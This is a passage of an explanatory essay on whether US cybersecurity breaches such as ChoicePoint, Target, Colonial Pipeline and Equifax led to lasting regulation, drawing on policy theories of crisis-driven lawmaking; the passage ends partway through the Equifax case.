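# Do Major Cybersecurity Breaches Produce Lasting Regulation, and What Does the Record Imply for AI?

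## How a breach becomes a rule, and what counts as lasting

A breach is an intrusion in which outsiders steal data from a computer system or gain control of it. The United States has no single cybersecurity law. Companies must follow a mix of federal statutes, agency regulations, contract terms and state laws, many of them written after a breach that made the news. Some people who work on AI policy expect AI regulation to arrive the same way, after an incident that frightens the public.

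In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the US East Coast, shut its line for several days after an attack with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data or systems until someone pays. Ten months later President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It orders a rule under which operators of essential services must report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. That was fast for Congress, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 the final rule was still awaiting White House approval, so a hospital hit by ransomware that week had no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA.

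### The steps from breach to duty

A response to a breach has to pass through seven steps to become a working duty: attention, a bill, a statute, a proposed rule, a final rule, enforcement and survival. It can stop at any of them.

Journalists, victims and congressional committees that call chief executives to testify draw attention to a breach. That attention creates what political scientists call a policy window, a short period when a law that could not have passed before becomes possible. A breach fails to hold attention when other news displaces it or when its harm is spread too thinly for anyone to feel.

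Any member of Congress can then introduce a bill, but committee chairs largely decide whether it advances. Several committees claim jurisdiction over cybersecurity, so rival bills are common. Members also fight over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. If a bill has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress, it dies and its sponsors must reintroduce it to try again.

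To become law, a bill needs the approval of both chambers and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president. Sponsors of small measures often attach them to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. *2022 Omnibus Spending Package Includes New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Requirements* (2022), by the law firm Kramer Levin, describes how this worked for CIRCIA. The Senate passed the reporting provisions by unanimous consent in early March 2022, House lawmakers added them to the annual spending bill, and Biden signed it on 15 March. The firm attributed the urgency of those weeks to fear of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), from the trade publication SC Media, cites Ukraine, the Colonial Pipeline attack and the 2020 SolarWinds breach. Crediting a law to one breach is therefore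 a judgment, and it usually overstates that breach's role.

A statute can impose a duty directly or tell an agency to write one. Congress often does the latter because agencies have the technical expertise, and it did so with CIRCIA. Under the U.S. Code, the reporting duties take effect only on dates that CISA sets in its final rule, and CISA must also define which organisations and incidents they cover. Congress allowed 24 months for a proposal and 18 more for the final rule. Even on that schedule, the duties would have taken effect more than four years after the pipeline shut down.

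The proposed rule starts a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes its draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, typically gives the public at least 30 days to respond, and reviews the comments before it issues a final rule. This is the best formal chance for affected firms to narrow the rule. The agency can also be late. A court may compel an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (updated July 2026). But someone has to sue, and the firms that would bear the duty have little reason to.

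Before an agency can publish a significant final rule, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it. The office checks the cost-benefit analysis, gathers objections from other agencies and considers whether the rule fits the president's policy, which under President Trump includes a "ten-for-one" limit on new regulations. The public cannot see the draft at this stage, but interested parties can ask for meetings about it. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, encouraged companies to do that for CIRCIA and suggested that they raise the rule's scope, timelines and compliance burden. Such lobbying is legal and often informative, but it is also one route to capture, in which a rule comes to suit the firms it was meant to bind.

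Even after publication, the rule generally cannot take effect for 30 days, Congress can overturn it through a fast-track resolution, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its authority.

Enforcement needs staff, money and legal powers. CIRCIA, for instance, lets CISA subpoena organisations that fail to report. But Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, and an agency can quietly decline to bring cases. The next stage is survival, which depends heavily on the legal form of the duty.

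### Legal forms, and what it takes to undo each

Officials who want to move quickly can choose a form of response that skips several of the seven steps, but these responses are usually less durable.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Whomever Congress names | Repeal, a sunset clause, a constitutional ruling |
| Agency rule | A federal agency | Firms within the agency's authority | A new rulemaking, a resolution of Congress, a court |
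| Emergency directive | An agency with special statutory powers | Usually one industry | Expiry or withdrawal |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies, and firms only indirectly | A later president's signature |
| Contract condition | Government purchasers | Firms that sell to the government | New purchasing terms, or a firm's exit from the market |
| Settlement | A regulator and one firm | That firm | The end of its term |
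| State law | A state legislature | Firms that do business with the state's residents | Repeal, a court ruling, or federal preemption |

Statutes are the hardest to remove. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead counted 89 major statutory repeals in 135 years. They also sorted 60 years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, as Ragusa describes in *Undoing Past Policies*. One reason is that sponsors of a new law can trade provisions for votes, while a repeal only restores the old position. Another is that new laws create groups with a stake in keeping them.

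That second reason probably applies less to cybersecurity duties than to, say, pensions. A security rule imposes costs on a few firms that know exactly what they pay, and spreads its benefits over customers who rarely notice them. Firms that sell compliance services may defend the rule, but they are a small lobby by comparison.

Congress can also undo a statute without repealing it, by cutting off its funding or letting it expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects firms that voluntarily share data about threats, has a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps the protections in force only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through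 2035. The U.S. Code also sets a seven-year limit on the cyber emergency powers that Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security in November 2021.

An agency must generally go through the same process to amend or repeal a rule as it did to issue it, according to a 2015 Supreme Court case cited in Harvard EELP's *EELP Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) adds that the agency must also give good reasons for the reversal and consider those who have come to rely on the old rule. These protections begin at publication. Until then, an agency can generally withdraw even a finished rule without consulting anyone, and recent presidents, soon after taking office, have told agencies to withdraw their predecessors' unpublished rules. A rule that takes longer than one presidential term to write therefore risks being withdrawn before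 it is published.

Emergency directives are much faster. Within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has authority over pipelines as well as airports, ordered pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA. It did not have to seek public comment first. Under the U.S. Code, an oversight board of senior officials must ratify or disapprove such a directive within 30 days. But the duty depends on renewal, and TSA can end it by letting the latest version expire. The Department of Homeland Security's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024) announced the board's ratification of pipeline directives 2021-01C and 2021-02D, whose closing letters mark successive reissues of orders first made in 2021.

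A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature. Richards (2021) noted in *Executive Orders* that a later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order. Presidents have left most orders in place, although revocation is more likely after the White House changes party. These orders are limited more by their reach than by the risk of revocation, since a president's instructions on cybersecurity mostly bind federal agencies.

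Contract conditions extend that reach. After SolarWinds, Biden's Executive Order 14028 told officials to rewrite the terms on which the government buys software and services. Congress preserved that route in CIRCIA, including the power to bar offenders from federal contracts. Exclusion is a greater threat than most fines to a company that earns much of its income from the government, but a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore these conditions.

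A settlement binds only the firm that signs it, but it can last a long time. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection regulator, commonly obtains orders that run for twenty years, and a firm cannot get out of one early just because a new administration has lost interest. State laws cover more companies, and legislatures can pass them while Congress is stuck, but they are vulnerable to federal preemption. If Congress responds to a breach with a mild federal standard that displaces stricter state ones, companies may end up with fewer duties than they had before the breach.

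### The test for a lasting rule

A lasting rule is a binding legal duty that took effect after a breach and was still in force five years later. Each part of the definition excludes something that politicians count as a response.

A duty is *binding* if ignoring it has a legal consequence, whether it falls on companies or government agencies. Guidance and voluntary programmes are not binding, and neither is the 2015 information-sharing law, which does not require firms to share anything. A duty also stops being binding when its penalty is removed. For example, Congress left the 2010 health-insurance mandate on the books but cut the penalty for having no insurance to zero.

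*In effect* means that the compliance date has passed. CIRCIA became law in 2022 but still did not meet this part of the test in November 2026.

For *still in force after five years*, the count starts on the day the duty takes effect, and a duty that officials renew or replace with an equivalent one counts as continuous. Any five-year period includes at least one presidential election, so a rule that meets this test has outlasted at least one chance for voters to change the administration. It may still be repealed, since Ragusa found that repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much rarer afterwards.

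No duty that followed a breach after 2021 could have reached its fifth anniversary by December 2026. The verdict on those breaches is therefore provisional, unless officials have already withdrawn the rule, in which case it has failed. Verdicts are also provisional for late rules that followed older breaches. For example, any rule CISA issues under CIRCIA cannot pass the five-year test before the end of 2031.

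How long a rule lasts doesn't show whether it works. A notification requirement can stay in force for twenty years while thefts of personal data keep rising, and a court can strike down a good security standard in its second year. Some rules may survive because they require so little that nobody bothers to challenge them. Whether breach laws reduced harm is a separate question with its own statistical evidence.

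### Nine breaches

The record covers nine breaches, all of them in the United States or of American systems:

- ChoicePoint, 2005: criminals posing as legitimate businesses bought personal records on more than 160,000 people from a data broker.
- Target, 2013: hackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a retail chain after getting in with a contractor's password.
- Office of Personnel Management, 2015: hackers whom US officials linked to China took files on about 22 million people, including background checks for security clearances.
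- Equifax, 2017: intruders used a flaw that the credit bureau had failed to patch, and took data on about 147 million Americans.
- SolarWinds, 2020: Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims through one supplier they all trust.
- Colonial Pipeline, 2021: a ransomware attack led to fuel shortages in the south-eastern states.
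- Exchange Online, 2023: Chinese hackers forged login credentials with a stolen Microsoft key and read the email of senior US officials.
- Change Healthcare, 2024: ransomware stopped a company that processes a large share of American medical claims, and exposed data on about 190 million people.
- Salt Typhoon, 2024: Chinese state hackers turned out to be inside several of the largest US telephone companies.

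These nine breaches were chosen because they are famous, which biases the list. Thousands of breaches happen every year, and the great majority produce no hearing and no bill. A famous breach has by definition already cleared the first of the seven steps, so the share of these nine that led to lasting rules will overstate the odds for an ordinary breach. Some breaches may also be famous because rules followed them. People remember ChoicePoint partly because state legislatures acted after it. The list also omits other large breaches, including Yahoo's, which affected all three billion of its accounts. With only nine cases, moving one from failure to success raises the share that led to lasting rules by eleven percentage points, so any base rate drawn from them can only be rough.

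## Theories of why crises do or do not change the law

Nine cases alone are too few to show why one breach changes the law and another doesn't. Political scientists and legal scholars have studied the same question over a longer record of crises, mostly market crashes, natural disasters and industrial accidents. Some of their theories explain how a law gets passed, and others explain what happens to it afterwards. Several contradict each other, and the breach cases can help settle those disagreements.

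### How a crisis produces a law

The best-known account is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that flow mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials decide that a condition needs action because a statistic has worsened or a disaster has drawn their attention. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and lobby groups draft and revise proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood. When circumstances bring the three together, a policy window opens, giving people a chance to change policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, restating the theory, describe that chance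 as often fleeting.

The streams are separate partly because people have their own reasons for promoting a solution. Kingdon took this idea from the garbage can model of how organisations make decisions. *Garbage Can*, a set of University of Utah course notes, quotes a passage saying that people generate solutions out of self-interest, for example to keep a job or expand a unit, and not because a problem has arisen. A company that sells encryption has reason to recommend it after any breach, however the intruders got in.

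Someone still has to attach the proposal to the problem, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law-review article on how Congress has regulated banks and markets, compares them to business entrepreneurs because they invest their own resources and reputation in the hope of a later return. In cybersecurity, the most likely policy entrepreneurs are members of the relevant congressional committees and their staff.

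People who want to use a policy window have to act quickly. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch. The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists Kingdon's reasons for closure, which include a crisis passing, a key person leaving and no single alternative emerging. A window also closes when the problem seems to have gone away, which is a particular risk after a breach because a company can announce within days that it has expelled the intruders and will pay for credit monitoring.

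If Kingdon is right, Congress either responds to a breach by passing a proposal that already existed or passes nothing. The theory is hard to refute in hindsight, since anyone can explain a bill's failure by saying that one stream was missing. A fair test is to check whether a law passed after a breach has the same main provisions as a bill introduced before the breach.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that open windows. He focused on "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful, widely noticed events that push a problem up the political agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The events could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to expand or contain the issue. These effects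 depended on the nature of the event and on who was already active in the field.

Both conditions look unfavourable for most breaches. After an oil spill, environmental organisations with members and budgets press for new rules, while the groups that speak for victims of data theft are small. The issue is also fairly easy to contain, because a company can blame exceptionally skilled foreign spies and so suggest that no rule could have stopped them. Much of the research on focusing events concerns disasters with a clear date, whereas intruders may spend months inside a network before anyone finds them. The Colonial Pipeline attack, with its fuel shortages, fits Birkland's definition far better than Salt Typhoon does.

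Birkland's work also raises the question of whether governments learn from disasters. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, a disaster can reveal policy failures and mobilise people to correct them. If that happens after breaches, the new rule should address the weakness that the intruders used. Kingdon's theory gives no reason to expect such a match, because the proposal existed before the breach. Comparing each rule with the cause of the breach that preceded it can therefore roughly distinguish learning from opportunism.

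The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in why the public stops caring. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event causes alarm, along with great confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and would require sacrifices from groups that benefit from the present arrangement.
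4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem, while a newer issue takes its place.
5. The issue enters a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought problems were prone to this cycle if most people did not suffer from them directly (the affected minority was usually below 15 per cent of the population), the harm came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject was not exciting in itself. Data theft has all three features to some degree. Equifax lost records on nearly half the country, but far fewer people lost money as a result. Customers enjoy cheap services from companies that collect their data, and most people find software patching dull. Downs would therefore expect a law to pass within months of a breach or not until the next one.

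A fourth theory is that accumulated events matter more than the latest one. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* summarises Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's work on "punctuated equilibrium", which holds that policymakers cannot process all the information they receive, so they watch a few indicators and neglect others. Errors accumulate until nobody can ignore them, and then policy changes a great deal at once before settling again. On this view, an eleventh breach could lead to a new law even if the first ten did not. The theory gives no way to estimate how many breaches it takes, which limits its use for forecasting.

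### What happens after enactment

Downs wrote that agencies and programmes created at the peak of public concern "almost always persist" after the public has moved on, and that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than those that have not. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the theory on changes in government organisations and found that activity was highest during the peak of public concern or just after it. That supports Downs on timing, though not necessarily on persistence. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the "War on Poverty". Congress replaced it three years after Downs's article appeared and abolished its successor in 1981, although some of the Office's programmes, such as Head Start, lasted decades longer.

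John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, expects much less post-crisis regulation to survive. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) begins with the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, cohesive groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, while banks have money and permanent lobbyists. A crash briefly reverses this advantage because politicians then find it worthwhile to do the work of organising the public. Once the crisis passes, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators implement the new law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

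Coffee's main recent example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US financial regulation in 2010 after the banking crisis. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) points in particular to the limits on bankers' incentive pay that the Act ordered. Regulators drafted elaborate rules but never adopted any, so the industry did not need a repeal. CIRCIA, which also lacks its final rule, could fail in the same way.

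The speed of the decline varies. Coffee notes that the securities and banking laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank went untouched for a few years at most. One suggested reason is that the villains of 1929 were more vivid and better matched to the reforms. Another is that the public does not understand technical rules and so does not defend them. Nobody could have sought to repeal mutual fund regulation after Bernard Madoff's fraud, but banks lobbied over the definition of a systemically important institution. For breaches, this implies that a duty whose results people can see, such as a letter telling them that a thief has their data, should outlast a duty about network architecture.

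Coffee does not say how long the curve lasts, so a rule that weakens after forty years fits the theory as well as one that weakens after four. The five-year test for a lasting rule also misses part of what Coffee describes, because a regulator can stop bringing cases while the duty stays legally binding. Testing the theory properly requires checking enforcement and later amendments as well as a rule's start and end dates.

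The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that some reforms last because groups gain a stake in them. In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano summarises his argument that these groups can block revision once they organise. Romano adds that firms that have already paid to comply have much less reason to seek repeal. Large firms may even come to like a rule, because compliance costs them less relative to their size and deters new competitors. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, described burdensome regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business.

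By this reasoning, rules that make companies build something expensive once, such as new systems or a compliance department, should last. Rules that impose recurring costs, or that firms can ignore until an incident happens, should attract steady opposition. The same reasoning suggests caution about durable rules, because some may last only because the biggest firms find them useful against smaller rivals, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

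Congress is also slow to revisit its laws. Romano cites the many points at which opponents can block a bill, the shortage of floor time, and regulators' tendency to keep the status quo. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that major repeals are rare. But a count of repeals leaves out rules that agencies never finished, exemptions that Congress added later, and provisions that nobody enforces, which make up most of Coffee's examples.

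Coffee and Romano read the history of one provision in opposite ways. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, required outside auditors to report on companies' internal financial controls. Coffee says the requirement was costly for smaller companies and officials quickly cut it back, with the audit regulator relaxing its standard in 2006 and Congress exempting newer public companies in 2012. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, stresses that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. Both have the dates right. The requirement still binds large companies, so it counts as a lasting rule, though a narrower one than Congress enacted.

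Whether a law is cut back may depend on who is left to defend it. Ziegler and Woolley argue in *After Dodd-Frank* that the politics of implementing a reform matter as much as the politics of passing it. They found that the fate of financial reform depended on expertise and new organisations, which theories of capture and business power leave out. One such organisation is Better Markets, a non-profit founded after the 2008 crisis to argue for the public interest in financial rules. The equivalent for breaches would be a group with enough technical knowledge to contest an industry's comments on a draft rule.

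### Whether crisis laws are bad laws

Romano thinks the durability of crisis laws is a problem. After a financial crisis, legislators who want re-election must act quickly and visibly, before anyone knows what caused it. They turn to ready-made proposals that policy entrepreneurs drew up for other purposes. Romano's main example is Sarbanes-Oxley, whose rules on audit committees and auditors' services had little research support before it passed and less afterwards. Congress also hands difficult questions to agencies, which it can then blame if the policy fails. Because these laws are hard to repeal, mistakes stay in force. Romano proposes that such laws include sunset clauses, powers to grant waivers, and small experiments.

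To test the first part of this argument, Romano examined 25 important US banking laws from 1927 to 2010 and three financial crises. A law counted as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end, and ten laws qualified. The odds that Congress would pass an important banking law were nearly four times as high in a crisis year as in other years, and the crisis-driven laws contained more regulation. Romano also found that crisis-driven laws clustered in time while the others did not, but this shows little, because laws classed by their closeness to a crisis will cluster anyway. The study also covers only three crises, one of which had a much weaker effect, and most of the laws were not crisis-driven.

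Other scholars dispute even that. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by how often later sources cite them and concluded that the pattern of laws following crises fits securities laws strongly but banking laws far less well. Romano considers that list unsuitable for testing the theory. They disagree partly about which laws count as important, and any list of famous breaches has the same problem.

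*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* raises a broader objection, based on the history of seven major laws between 1913 and 2020. Financial crises prompted legislation, but so did close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic. Policy entrepreneurs rarely got their proposals through without substantial changes, and the coalitions behind the laws were temporary, sometimes breaking up during the debate. The article concludes that predicting which events will lead to a law is nearly impossible. If that holds for breaches, a base rate can be used to estimate roughly how often laws follow them, but not to predict which breach will produce one.

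Coffee replies to Romano differently, conceding that crisis laws often contain flaws but arguing that the industry usually gets those removed quickly. Reformers who waited for a calm moment, in Coffee's view, would never defeat the industry. This seems right about the politics, although it assumes that the industry will remove only the flaws. It also suggests that sunset clauses help whichever side is better organised, because opponents of a law that needs renewal only have to block a vote. Industry supports the 2015 information-sharing law, but a security duty that cost firms money would have fewer supporters when it came up for renewal.

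How Congress passes a crisis law may also affect whether the law lasts. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that Congress often passes crisis laws without a legislative hearing, on party-line votes and under rules that restrict amendments. Cybersecurity bills do not always follow that pattern. The Senate passed CIRCIA's provisions by unanimous consent, so a new majority has less reason to attack them than it had to attack Dodd-Frank.

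The delays after Dodd-Frank show how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, reports that four years after the law passed, regulators had missed 45 per cent of the deadlines for its rules and had not yet proposed nearly a quarter of the rules it required. The essay blames the way Congress wrote the law in a crisis and rejects industry capture as the cause. Either explanation would lead us to expect late rules, so CIRCIA's missed deadline alone does not show whether lobbying or poor drafting is responsible. Better evidence would be what changed between the proposed and final rules, and who asked for the changes.

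### Predictions to test against the breaches

| Theory | Whether a law passes | Whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon: three streams | Only if a proposal was ready before the breach and someone promotes it in time | No clear prediction |
| Birkland: focusing events | More likely if the harm is sudden and visible and organised groups take up the issue | More likely, by extension, if those groups stay active |
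| Downs: issue-attention cycle | Within months of the breach, before the public sees the cost | New agencies and programmes usually survive, with less money and attention |
| Baumgartner and Jones: punctuated equilibrium | Rarely, then on a large scale after many neglected warnings | Yes, until the next large shift |
| Coffee: Regulatory Sine Curve | Yes, if the crisis is severe enough to overcome industry resistance | Weakens through delay, poor enforcement and amendment |
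| Patashnik: new interests | No clear prediction | Yes, if the law creates organised supporters or firms have already paid to comply |
| Romano: iron law | Yes, quickly, with recycled proposals | Yes, including the mistakes |
| *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* | Unpredictable from the event alone | No clear prediction, though the coalition behind it is often short-lived |

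## Case histories: theft of personal data, from ChoicePoint to Equifax

One way to test these predictions is to trace individual breaches through bills, hearings, letters and the recollections of people involved. This can establish the order of events, who wrote a rule and what its supporters said about it.

Tracing a law back to a breach cannot show what legislators would have done if the breach had not happened. Their stated reasons are weak evidence, since anyone promoting a bill will cite the latest scandal. Comparisons help a little, for example when the same chamber votes on similar proposals before and after a breach, or when many states act within a few months.

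### California, 2002

In 2002 California passed the first US breach notification law, which requires organisations to tell people when outsiders may have taken their data. Joseph Simitian, then a new state Assembly member, described its origins in a talk printed in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). Simitian had listed nine online privacy issues and passed over breach notice as too ambitious. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley's law school suggested trying it anyway. Another adviser thought it would at least be something to give away in negotiations. Simitian's bill, which also dealt with website privacy policies, passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed in the 80-member chamber.

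Meanwhile, on 5 April, intruders broke into a state data centre that held payroll records on about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 state legislators. Staff discovered the break-in on 7 May, and the state told the employees on 21 May. Skinner (2003) adds in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* that the server sat outside the centre's firewall and that staff had installed a needed security patch on a similar server but not on this one.

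Steve Peace, who chaired the state Senate's privacy committee, held a hearing in June. Peace and Simitian then each replaced the text of an existing bill with the same breach-notice language. On 31 August the Assembly gave Simitian's version final approval unanimously and without debate. The governor signed both bills. Lawyers usually cite Peace's version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). The law took effect on 1 July 2003.

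The change from a bare majority to unanimity suggests that the break-in mattered, but the two votes were on different texts. The later bill left out privacy policies and had been amended several times. It also covered state agencies, which Simitian thinks pleased Republicans who wanted to scold the bureaucracy.

The sequence fits Kingdon's theory well, because the proposal came first and the break-in gave legislators a reason to pass it. The evidence that California learned from the break-in is mixed, because the new law addressed the delay in telling employees but did not require patches or firewalls, which might have kept the intruders out.

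Businesses influenced the final text. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, wrote to Peace in June to oppose the bill. It estimated that one Californian member with 15 million shareholders would spend about $5 million on postage after a single breach. It also argued that notices would publicise hackers, and that a company that never looked for intruders would never have anything to report. This last objection was a good one, and the final law did not resolve it, because organisations must give notice only after they discover a breach.

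Other complaints in the letter had more effect. The draft covered data that an unauthorised person "may have" accessed, while the final law covers data that the organisation reasonably believes such a person acquired. Legislators also exempted encrypted data and good-faith access by employees, and let organisations use cheaper forms of notice if letters would cost more than $250,000. Simitian listed most of these changes as concessions to industry. The changes narrowed the law but kept the basic duty to tell people about breaches.

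### ChoicePoint and the other states

In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a Georgia data broker that held about 19 billion records, disclosed that it had sold some of them to criminals. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005), it first notified only the 35,000 Californians affected, because only California required it. Mark (2008) writes in *Congress Still AWOL on Data Breach Disclosures* that the company admitted it would not have told anyone without that law. The consumer advocate Edmund Mierzwinski (2005) told a Senate committee that attorneys general in other states then pressed ChoicePoint to notify victims everywhere. The company's first national count of victims was about 145,000, which later rose to 163,000.

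*Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018) wrongly places the ChoicePoint breach in 2008, the year another company bought ChoicePoint. Most states had notification laws by then, so a reader who relied on this date would conclude that the laws came before the breach.

Within days, legislators in Georgia proposed a bill modelled on California's. *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2005) listed 16 states that had enacted notification laws by July, with two more bills awaiting a governor's signature. By December, 35 states had considered data security bills and 22 had passed them, according to *Data Security* (Stevens, 2006). *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) listed 44 states with breach notification laws by June 2009, most of them based on California's. In 2018, Alabama became the fiftieth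 state with such a law.

No other state copied California's law in 2003 or 2004, so the rush to copy it in 2005 is good evidence that the ChoicePoint breach had an effect. But other breaches were also in the news. LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank soon disclosed losses of their own, and by the end of October a consumer group had counted 80 breaches in eight months, involving more than 50 million people. California's law prompted many of these disclosures, which in turn persuaded other states to pass the same law.

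California's law was also unusually easy to copy. Legislators needed a response within one session, and they could adapt its text in days. Adopting it cost a state almost nothing, because it needed no new agency or inspectors and the company that lost the data paid for the letters. It had also been in force for 20 months without the disasters its opponents had predicted. Large companies already had to comply with it for their Californian customers, so each additional state law cost them fairly little, and they put more effort into asking Congress for a single national rule than into opposing state laws.

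Notification laws did not address the cause of the ChoicePoint breach, the company's failure to check who its customers were. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed that failure in a January 2006 settlement. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million to compensate consumers, and agreed to verify its customers and undergo outside audits every two years until 2026. The settlement did not bind other data brokers, which were subject only to the new notification laws.

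### Target and the federal bills that failed

The ChoicePoint breach alarmed Congress as much as it did the states. Regan counts almost 20 bills on breach notification in the two years after it, and committees approved six of them. Eight committees had some claim to jurisdiction over the subject. In 2006 the House Financial Services Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee each replaced the text of the other's bill with its own, and neither bill reached a vote of the full House. The House passed a later bill in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

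Congress did pass narrower laws. After a thief took a laptop with data on 26.5 million veterans from the home of a Department of Veterans Affairs employee in 2006, Congress ordered the department to write notification rules for its own records. In 2009, as part of an economic stimulus law that paid for electronic health records, it required hospitals, doctors and health insurers to tell patients about breaches. That requirement overrode contrary state laws but left stricter ones in place.

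The Target breach in late 2013 gave supporters of a general law another chance. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2015) described its hearing of 5 February 2014 as a response to attacks on retailers. At a U.S. Senate (2014) hearing in March, the majority's staff presented an analysis of the breach. As Claims Journal (2014) reported in February, most of the bills that senators revived had already failed. Supporters had several of the ready proposals that Kingdon thought necessary, but these were evidently not enough to pass a law.

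The main obstacle to a federal law was preemption. Retailers wanted it to replace the state laws, and Target's chief financial officer told Congress that one standard was easier to follow than 47. Consumer groups replied that every federal proposal was weaker than the strictest state laws. California, unlike Ohio and Montana, required notice even if a breach was unlikely to cause harm. State attorneys general worried about losing the power to bring cases. Lisa Madigan of Illinois would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed, but Lee Terry, the Republican leading the effort in the House, saw no reason to add a 48th standard to the existing 47.

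Both positions made sense, because a federal minimum would have left companies subject to every state law, while a federal maximum would have taken away protection that many consumers already had. Each side therefore preferred the existing patchwork to the other side's bill. By passing their own laws, the states had made a federal law harder to pass, since consumer groups now had less to gain from one and more to lose.

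The bills of 2015 met the same problem. H.R. 1770 would have required notice within 30 days, but only for breaches that caused financial harm, and would have overridden many stricter state laws. It passed the Energy and Commerce Committee 29–20 on party lines, and its Democratic co-sponsor voted against it, according to *National Breach Standard Takes a Step Forward*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The National Consumers League said the bill would weaken protections in 38 states. That July, state attorneys general wrote to Congress urging it not to displace their states' laws, and Courthouse News thought the letter was aimed at this bill. ProPublica lists no action on it after 3 January 2017, the day the 114th Congress ended.

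Business was divided as well. A rival bipartisan bill, H.R. 2205, passed the Financial Services Committee 46–9, as *House Financial Services Committee Passes Data Security Bill* (2015) records. Credit unions backed it, but convenience stores complained that it would impose enormous costs on them while sparing banks. The dispute was partly about money, since banks and credit unions pay to replace cards when a retailer loses the numbers. H.R. 2205 never became law either.

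The Target breach did have some consequences outside Congress. Kentucky passed a notification law in April 2014, leaving only three states without one. In 2017 Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia, and promised to improve its security. The card networks' October 2015 deadline for shops to accept chip cards probably did more to protect shoppers, but the networks had set it before the breach, through private contracts.

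### Equifax

Equifax should have been an easier case for reformers. The breach exposed the Social Security numbers and birth dates of about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company, which got their data from lenders. The cause was also easy to explain. Equifax had not patched a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, although a patch had been available since March 2017. Intruders used the flaw from May. Equifax noticed them on 29 July, after staff renewed a certificate whose expiry had stopped a monitoring device from inspecting traffic. It told the public on 7 September. Richard Smith, who had just resigned as chief executive, testified at four congressional hearings in three days that October.

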